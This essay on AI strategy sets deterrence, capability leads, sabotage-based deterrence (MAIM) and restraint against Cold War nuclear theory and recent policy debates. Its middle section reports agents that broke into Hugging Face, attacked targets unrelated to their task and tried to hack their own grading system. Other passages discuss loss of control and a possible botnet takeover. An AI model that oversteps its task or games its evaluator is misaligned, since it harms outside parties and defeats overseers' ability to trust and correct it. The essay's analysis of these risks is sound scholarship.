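# Deterrence, capability leads and restraint in advanced AI

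## What deterrence, a capability lead and restraint mean

Deterrence, capability leads and restraint are three ways in which governments and AI companies hope to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Advanced AI here includes today's strongest systems and, beyond them, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The two main fears are that a hostile state might build superintelligence first and use it against everyone else, and that the system might escape its builder's control. Strategists developed most of the vocabulary during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had weapons the other could not defend against, and some of it dates back to the armies and navies of the two world wars.

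### Deterrence and its conditions

Deterring someone means keeping them from acting by making them expect that the act will fail or will do them more harm than good. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita quotes the theorist Glenn Snyder as saying that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. For example, a secret minefield can defend a border, but it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it is there.

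Deterrence therefore takes more than having weapons. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book on military threats, illustrates this with a character from a Joseph Conrad novel. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks unharmed past the London police with one hand on a detonator in his pocket. He knows that the explosive alone doesn't protect him. The police keep away because they believe he would blow himself up.

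A state's threat to defend its own territory is much easier to believe than its promise to defend another state's. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a promise to protect Berlin meant risking an attack on Washington. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, describes one remedy, which was to station American troops in Germany and Japan as a "trip-wire". Their deaths in an invasion would draw the United States into the war even if it wanted to stay out.

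The opponent also has to know which act will bring the response. A trip-wire helps here too, because it marks the forbidden ground more reliably than words do. Before the Cuban crisis of 1962, the United States had warned against installing weapons on the island, but the Soviet Union installed them anyway. Schelling attributes this to some part of the warning being unclear or not believed. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, advises the United States to be specific about the acts it means to deter and how it is likely to react.

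The remaining condition for deterrence is assurance, which people who think of deterrence as toughness tend to forget. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side also hears, in Schelling's words, "And if you stop I won't." An opponent who expects to be shot either way may as well grab for the gun. Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the opponent may even need to hear what the threatener does *not* want, since otherwise a limited demand can look like the first of many. The RAND researchers say that an aggressor's paranoia and desperation cause deterrence to fail as often as opportunism does.

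Even a threat that meets all these conditions can fail. *Conventional Deterrence* (Mearsheimer, 2018), an interview about the political scientist John Mearsheimer's book of the same name, gives two examples, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Leaders in both countries thought their military chances were poor but went to war because they considered the political situation worse than the risk.

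Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent do something. A deterrer can set up a trip-wire and wait, preferably forever, while a compeller has to start something, set a deadline and explain how much compliance is enough. Stopping an activity that the opponent has already begun is partly compellence, so threatening an AI project that is already running is harder than deterring one from starting.

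### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that an act will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that retaliation will follow even if the act succeeds.

Denial worked as a conventional deterrent in the autumn of 1939. After Poland fell, Hitler wanted to attack France at once, but his generals held him back because they doubted they could win. This required no threat to German cities, and Mearsheimer regards punishment of civilians as unimportant in conventional deterrence generally. Denial worked only until the Germans had a good plan of attack. In 1940 their tanks broke through the Ardennes and France collapsed. In Mearsheimer's theory, as the RAND study summarises it, deterrence tends to hold when an attacker faces a long war of attrition and to fail when the attacker has the means for a quick, decisive thrust.

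The standard examples of deterrence by punishment are nuclear. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Retaliation would have made firing a missile ruinous, though it would not have stopped the missile itself. Schelling noticed that the threat conflicted with Kennedy's own policy of keeping responses proportionate to the provocation, but still thought the threat "not entirely incredible".

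A rough formula, which Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George, helps to compare the two. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the deterrer responds, C the attacker's cost, R the further damage the attacker risks, and B the benefit of a successful attack. Suppose the prize is worth 10. A retaliatory strike that would cost the attacker 90 in all deters once its probability exceeds 10 per cent. A local defence that would cost only 10 has to be more than 50 per cent likely. Punishment, then, can work at long odds, which is fortunate, because the odds often are long: a government may well hesitate to carry out a threat that invites its own destruction. Denial does less damage but is easier to believe, since the rival can count the defending troops and has to guess at the will to retaliate.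 (The formula assumes that an attacker who meets a response also loses the prize. If a punished attacker keeps it, the first threshold rises to about 11 per cent.) Snyder himself warned that nobody can separate the two functions with complete sharpness, and most real strategies mix them.

### The security dilemma

All this assumes that one side wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asks what happens when neither does. He starts by observing that many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The others arm in response, the first state takes this as proof of hostility, and all of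 them end up poorer and in more danger.

The dilemma makes it hard to know when to recommend deterrence. According to McCallion, Jervis held that a failure to deter helps explain the Second World War, while a spiral of mutual fear helps explain the First. Firmness would have helped prevent the Second but made the First more likely, and a government facing a rival cannot be certain which situation it is in.

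How severe the dilemma is depends on two variables. One is whether the offence or the defence has the advantage. Jervis splits this into a matter of cost (does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of offence?) and a matter of timing (is it better to strike first or to absorb the blow?). The cost ratio mostly affects arms races, and the timing affects whether a crisis turns into a war. The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. A fortress cannot march on a neighbour's capital, so a state that builds only fortresses reveals something about its intentions. Together the variables give four possible worlds:

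| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and crises reward the first to strike. | The dilemma exists, but states can often find compatible ways to be secure. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. An attacker's preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. |

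Jervis placed most periods of history in the upper right and Europe before 1914 close to the upper left. The European case shows that beliefs about a new technology can be as dangerous as the technology itself. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if the generals had understood this. But they expected short, decisive wars, so they rushed to mobilise.

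A larger offensive advantage may not always be worse for states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best under a strong defensive advantage, worse as the advantage shifts towards offence, and somewhat better again when offence becomes very strong.

General-purpose AI does not fit well in the lower row of the table, because the same model can help its owner find flaws both in a rival's software and in their own. A rival who watches the model being trained therefore learns little about what the owner intends.

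### Mutual assured destruction

Jervis argued that nuclear weapons could produce something close to the best of the four worlds, even though they ought to have produced the worst, since no state can reliably defend its cities against them. The outcome depends on second-strike capability, which means having nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Missiles on submarines are the usual example, because an attacker has to find them before it can destroy them. When both sides have such forces, each could destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Neither side then gains by shooting first in a crisis, and neither has a purely military reason to match every missile the other builds, so long as enough of its own would survive.

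Under MAD, missile defences can undermine the other side's ability to deter an attack. Suppose one side built interceptors that could shoot down a modest number of missiles. They would be of little use against a full attack, but their owner could strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, and use the interceptors against those launched in retaliation. The other side would then want more missiles, or would be tempted to use the ones it had before losing them. This is why Jervis remarked that, where deterrence is concerned, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". One reason for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was to keep both populations vulnerable. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to two small sites each, later reduced to one. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Some advocates of arms control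 opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they would protect the means of retaliation.

History matched the theory only in part. The two superpowers never fought each other directly, but their planners kept looking for ways out of MAD, chiefly through "counterforce", the targeting of the enemy's nuclear weapons. McCallion notes that the combined arsenals grew to nearly 70,000 warheads despite several arms control agreements. Some also worried that stability at the nuclear level might make smaller wars seem safe to start. McCallion finds few examples of that, the main one being the short war between India and Pakistan in 1999. MAD depends on forces that can hide, which raises the separate question of whether AI could find the submarines.

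Second-strike forces remove the motive for pre-emptive attack but not for preventive attack. A pre-emptive attack aims to get in ahead of an imminent blow, as the armies of 1914 hoped to do when each tried to disrupt the other's mobilisation. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, which was Israel's purpose in bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", though he also said that no government which thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment. Prevention comes too late once a rival has a secure second strike, so the temptation to attack is greatest while the rival is still building one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals can be expected to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, also relies on rivals acting before the capability is complete.

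### Capability leads

A capability lead is the distance, in performance or in months, between one actor's best AI and the next actor's. The United States had a similar lead in nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country that had them. It then debated whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough for the country to survive even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Supporters, Jervis records, believed that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

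A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage when it is large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites a comparison between a state with a monopoly on superintelligence and the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The usual argument that a small lead could grow that large relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, stronger AI. If each generation takes less time to develop than the last, a head start of a few months might widen.

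The same essay gives reasons for caution. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and a country's ability to absorb a technology often mattered more than having invented it. A decisive lead might also be hard to recognise, because there is no physical test for superintelligence like the one for a nuclear explosion. Even after British and American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some senior American officials would not believe that the American monopoly was over.

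### Safety and security

Safety here means that no accident happens, and security means that no hostile act succeeds. A warhead that explodes while a crew is moving it is a safety failure, and one that an enemy fires is a security failure. Measures against one kind of failure can make the other more likely. For example, keeping forces ready to launch immediately makes them harder to catch by surprise but leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false.

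The gravest accident with AI is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. As the Modern War Institute essay explains, nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also requires controlling the system itself, which might outwit its makers. A system that escaped control would act like an enemy. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that such a system would have different motivations from a human adversary and might be impossible to deter. This follows from Schelling's account, in which whoever makes a threat has to know what the adversary treasures and fears.

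The dispute over AI strategy is largely about trading one of these goods for the other. A developer that hurries to stay ahead of a hostile state gains security but may lose time for testing, while one that slows down to test may let somebody worse take the lead. How good either trade is depends on how likely each kind of failure is, and people who agree on all the definitions above disagree widely about those likelihoods.

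### Restraint

Restraint means choosing not to build, deploy or exploit a capability one could have. Restraint in development differs from restraint in use. Japan and the United States both held back from building in 1922, when Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so that each would find it hard to attack the other. Kennedy held back from using force during the Cuban missile crisis, when he resisted his advisers' proposal to bomb anti-aircraft missile sites on the island.

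The naval bargain eased relations for a time but had broken down by 1941. Jervis's analysis suggests that such bargains are more likely to last when states could survive being cheated. Even states that would all prefer to cooperate may defect if they doubt one another, especially when being cheated would be fatal. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does, and its patience makes it less frightening to others. If a rival's secret AI project could produce a decisive advantage within months, a state might have very little room to wait safely.

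Some people think a capability lead would keep us safe. The most responsible actor would stay far enough ahead that no rival could threaten it, and would use the time gained to make its systems safe. Others favor deterrence, in which nobody dares to seek dominance because the rest would stop or punish the attempt. A third group favors restraint, arguing that a system nobody knows how to control endangers its builder as much as its builder's enemies, no matter who builds it first.

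## The case for security through a capability lead

People who seek safety through a capability lead start by predicting that somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any one government or company decides. Private investors in the United States put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, according to Adam Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that China's DeepSeek had joined them. If any of these companies stopped, the others would carry on.

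The next claim is that whoever leads may gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei pictures a nation with 100 million AI "geniuses" in its data centres. Ten million each could work on military strategy, making drones, gathering and analysing intelligence, and other tasks. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. Recursive self-improvement might then stop the lagging nation from ever catching up, which Segal considers possible for middling AI powers such as India and Japan. Even a one in ten chance of such an outcome would justify a good deal of effort to secure the lead.

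An authoritarian government with a lead in advanced AI would be dangerous to its neighbours and might never lose power at home. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire, and such refusals are one of the usual ways regimes fall. Amodei fears that a drone army would obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to resist, and that AI could work out private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. A regime with both tools would no longer face the risk of its forces refusing orders. Elected governments could misuse the same tools, so Amodei also wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic law enforcement.

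Supporters of a capability lead argue that democracies should build advanced AI first because somebody will build it, the first to do so may dominate the rest, and domination by a dictatorship would be the worst outcome. This argument works only if nobody can arrange for everyone to wait. Most supporters think nobody can, mainly because they don't see how to check whether a rival is keeping its word.

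The argument so far is about who holds power, and it assumes that developers can control what they build. To address the fear of losing control, proponents add the premise that only a developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind. Suppose the leader could reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months and its rival in 18. The leader could then test for up to six extra months without falling behind. If the two were level, every month of testing would put the rival a month ahead. On this premise, a lead gives the leader time for safety work, though nothing in the premise requires the leader to use the time that way.

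People who accept most of this reasoning still disagree about who should do the leading, and about what to do with the margin.

### A government-led bid for monopoly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most ambitious version of the case in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Vast numbers of copies of such an AI could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what even an ordinary technological gap does in war. The coalition, with equipment some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

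Aschenbrenner concluded that start-ups should not run such a project. He thought the AI labs' security was so weak that Chinese spies could steal the essential algorithms, and later the models themselves, which would eliminate the lead almost immediately. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, with the kind of secrecy that surrounds nuclear weapons. He also wanted the largest computing clusters built in America.

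In his plan, a larger lead leaves more room for safety work. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could "cash in" some of it to put extra work into controlling its systems during the fastest stretch of progress. A two-month lead would be too short for this. Once rivals saw that they were going to lose, the United States could offer them a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

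A few months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted part of this agenda. The first recommendation of its November 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement.

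The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for securing a lasting lead, since the American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended after four years, partly because of Soviet spies. But by Aschenbrenner's reasoning, four years would be ample, because recursive self-improvement could make even a much shorter monopoly decisive. If recursive self-improvement did not happen, a government would have nationalised an industry to gain a lead of only a few years.

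### Winning by removing regulation

The Trump administration also wants to win, but would rather leave the companies alone than take them over. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He expected the countries that built the power stations and chip factories to win it. In *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration explained why it wanted to be first: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It also expected the winner to gain economic and military benefits.

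In this version, regulation is mainly a handicap that American companies would be foolish to accept. The plan directed agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, reconsider past actions of the Federal Trade Commission, and consider a state's treatment of AI when awarding federal money. It also addressed safety. Its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), national security assessments and measures against biological threats. The administration was willing to fund safety research but opposed rules that would make companies wait for the results.

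The White House held to this position in 2026. It proposed a framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, President Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president", as quoted in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026).

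Later that month, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although he had made some progress on the subject with President Xi.

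Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds an argument that the president left out. Leavy sees two ways to win, which are to reach superintelligence first or to make the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everybody else builds on. China is already ahead on the second. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants every new model to have an owner who can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Leavy therefore expects a slowdown on Amodei's terms to damage American open models and leave the developing world to Chinese ones.

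This is a reasonable worry about market share, but it has little to do with the safety premise. While a popular open model gives its maker influence, it leaves the maker fewer months for testing because rivals can study the model and build on it.

### A coalition that leads and takes care

At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, Anthropic complained that the discussion had paid too little attention to "the need for democracies to keep the lead" and to the risks of AI. The company wants both a lead and precautions, and Amodei has spent two years working out how to combine them.

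Amodei first set out the idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, calling it "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. It would use the resulting advantage to achieve military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off taking the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

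Three months later he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the case to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027 and asked for strong export controls.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, dealt mainly with dangers, among them AI systems that escape control and governments that use AI to seize power. He nevertheless argued that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, because autocracies would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, by denying chips to autocracies for a few years and using the buffer this gave them to build AI more carefully. A reviewer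 for Quartz thought the essay also read as a positioning statement by a man helping to lead the gold rush he described. His stake in the industry is a good reason to check the argument closely, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Amodei's June 2026 essay gave more detail on both halves of the plan. At home, the government would be able to block the release of a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Abroad, coalition members would share chips and defend one another, and they would have to renounce AI-powered repression. Less naturally aligned countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. The news site The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The description is apt, and Amodei might not object to it, since he compares AI's effect on geopolitics to that of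 nuclear weapons.

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought a slight moderation was enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. Left unchecked, self-improvement could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

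The second is an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He added that other companies, including his own, had had similar but less severe incidents.

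He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause when others first proposed one in 2023. The models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act on their own to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models show plenty of what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

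His plan for getting that time has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
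2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If all the American companies slow down together, none of them falls behind the others commercially, but the national lead depends on China. According to the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than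 that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and end up "in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

However, a lead shrinks as the leader uses it. In the earlier example, a leader that used all six of its spare months would reach the dangerous level at the same time as its rival. The claim therefore holds only if the United States stays first by a smaller margin, China slows down as well, or China lacks the means to use the time. Amodei would like China to slow down, but he isn't counting on it. He repeated in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

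### What export controls are for

Export controls are meant to deny China the chips it needs to build advanced AI. They can lengthen a lead without requiring anyone in the leading country to go faster. In the earlier example, the leader needs 12 months and the rival needs 18. If a shortage of chips stretches the rival's schedule to 30 months, the leader's margin grows from six months to 18. The leader can then triple the time it spends on testing and still come first. For someone who fears both China and loss of control of AI, this is about the only policy that reduces one danger without increasing the other.

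Chips are a good target for export controls because a lead in ideas is hard to defend. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and spies steal what isn't published. Advanced chips are physical objects that developers need in enormous numbers. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, can make the best chips or the machines that print them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. "Controllable" matters as much as "significant" here, because Washington can do very little about China's supply of engineers or electricity. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies' lead in computing power partly to the controls, and says the task now is largely to avoid squandering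 it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that was nearly as capable as American models and had apparently cost much less to train. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed, but Amodei thought they had become more important. He argued that when developers find a cheaper method, they spend the savings on training a stronger model, so the developer with the most chips stays ahead. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might use them to make their advantage last.

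Supporters of a lead don't all accept this. Some want to sell American chips widely, including to China, so that foreign developers come to depend on American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful though not top-of-the-line AI chip, to approved customers in China. Amodei thinks this treats AI like another telecommunications product. He wants tighter export controls and, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), now backs three bills in Congress that would tighten them. Part of the disagreement is about what a lead consists of, since export controls reduce a lead measured in customers.

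The controls also don't stop a rival from stealing a finished model, or from "distilling" it by training its own model on the finished model's answers. Avi Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is illusory if China can gain most of it overnight in these ways, and that the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. Anthropic has tried to make distillation harder by refusing to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Parrack lists better security as one benefit of pacing, because labs need time to improve it.

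### A lead in what?

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that the argument leaves unclear which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has AI running in more factories, cars and hospitals. China might be ahead in robotics and America in military software. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Amodei uses drones as an example of how China could dominate, but they require minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units as well as AI.

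On this view, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could use AI to attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. Ranking higher on a leaderboard would not in itself give it such an advantage. Bauschard therefore asks whether an advantage works outside the benchmark, can be deployed at scale, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next release.

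The objection weakens some versions of the case more than others, because they depend on different kinds of lead. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a lead that is large enough to be decisive in war and lasts long enough to be turned into weapons. The Action Plan mostly aims for the largest ecosystem, which a country could have without being ahead in capability at all. For Amodei's safety budget, a few months' lead in the most capable models would be of some use even if it were not decisive in war. A writer who switches between these senses of "lead" can make a few months' lead on benchmarks sound like military supremacy.

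Parrack gives the most definite reply by measuring the lead in computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead of several years, whereas its lead in research is only a few months. Compute matters more as AI improves, because it can be used to run AI researchers as well as experiments. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The difference in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because researchers can't do everything in parallel. An American lab that had given up some of its lead to work on safety could therefore match its rival's pace with only part of its own compute.

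The remaining compute would run AI workers. Say China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China put half a unit into research and the United States matched it, China would have half a unit left and the United States eight and a half, or 17 times as much. Parrack argues that even with models no better than China's, the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. Pacing might not slow progress much, either. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays.

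This answers "on what?" and "by how much?" more clearly than Amodei does, and it makes his claim about keeping the lead easier to believe. "For how long?" is harder to answer. The advantage lasts only while China remains short of chips, so the reply depends heavily on the export controls. Parrack also considers other ways it could fail, for instance if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. The reply works better for some kinds of conflict than for others. Nine times as many AI workers could be a very large advantage in cyberwarfare, where the work is done in software, but they would help less in a drone war, where a country also has to build the drones.

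Amodei could answer that sufficiently powerful AI would overcome such shortages, since the millions of AI geniuses he describes would be working on drone factories. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make up for a lack of factories, minerals and alliances, we should assume that the United States will still control it. The lead argument therefore requires AI that is strong enough to decide a contest between great powers but still obeys its owner. The safety premise is an attempt to make that combination more likely by giving the leader time to work on control.

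Security through a capability lead also depends on the rival not acting before the lead becomes durable. A lead large enough to make Americans feel safe could give China a reason to act early. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

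## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Supporters of a capability lead regard the chance that a rival will strike early as a hazard. In March 2025 three Americans made that risk the basis of a strategy in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an AI risk research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence on its own, and argued that if everyone expected this, nobody would try. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

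### Why a rival would act

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everybody's if it loses control. The rivals are in danger either way, so they don't need to agree on which outcome is likelier. A general who dismisses runaway AI as fiction still has good reason to fear a superintelligence that an enemy controls.

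The danger from an obedient AI depends on what it could do. Proponents of this kind of deterrence think it might design "superweapons", such as missile defences good enough to end mutual assured destruction, though military analysts disagree about how likely that is. Promises of peaceful use wouldn't reassure rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. Once a state had such a lead, nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

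The authors expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully autonomous AI research. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, while an AI that was good at AI research could run as 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. In theory that is 50,000 times as much research labour, although a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the gain. A developer would also be most likely to lose control during this process, because people would barely supervise it. For that reason Hendrycks and Khoja think even the developer's allies would be alarmed.

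They therefore want to deter the recursion but not today's AI-assisted research. The line between the two has become harder to draw. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that recursive self-improvement had begun, and a laboratory can move gradually from assisted to autonomous research. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can still work if the line is somewhat unclear, and they expect governments to clarify it by talking to each other.

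### The escalation ladder

The threatened actions form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then covertly sabotage the rival's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and then attack the same places physically. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

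Force against data centres had been proposed before. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his view that the signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use force, or milder measures, without one.

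The milder options make the threat easier to believe. In Schelling's example, the French doubted that America would risk its own cities for theirs, and a threat to bomb a data centre inside a nuclear power is open to the same doubt. Few people doubt that states will spy on each other or hack each other's computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers physical attacks probably unnecessary, and recommends that states improve their ability to disrupt dangerous projects by cyberattack so that they aren't tempted to use missiles.

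### Why the authors think no project is safe

A frontier data centre is enormous and gives off a lot of heat. The authors say that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a difficult engineering problem, and enlarging the site would be close to impossible if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Meanwhile, rivals would have years to sabotage the construction or threaten something else the builder valued.

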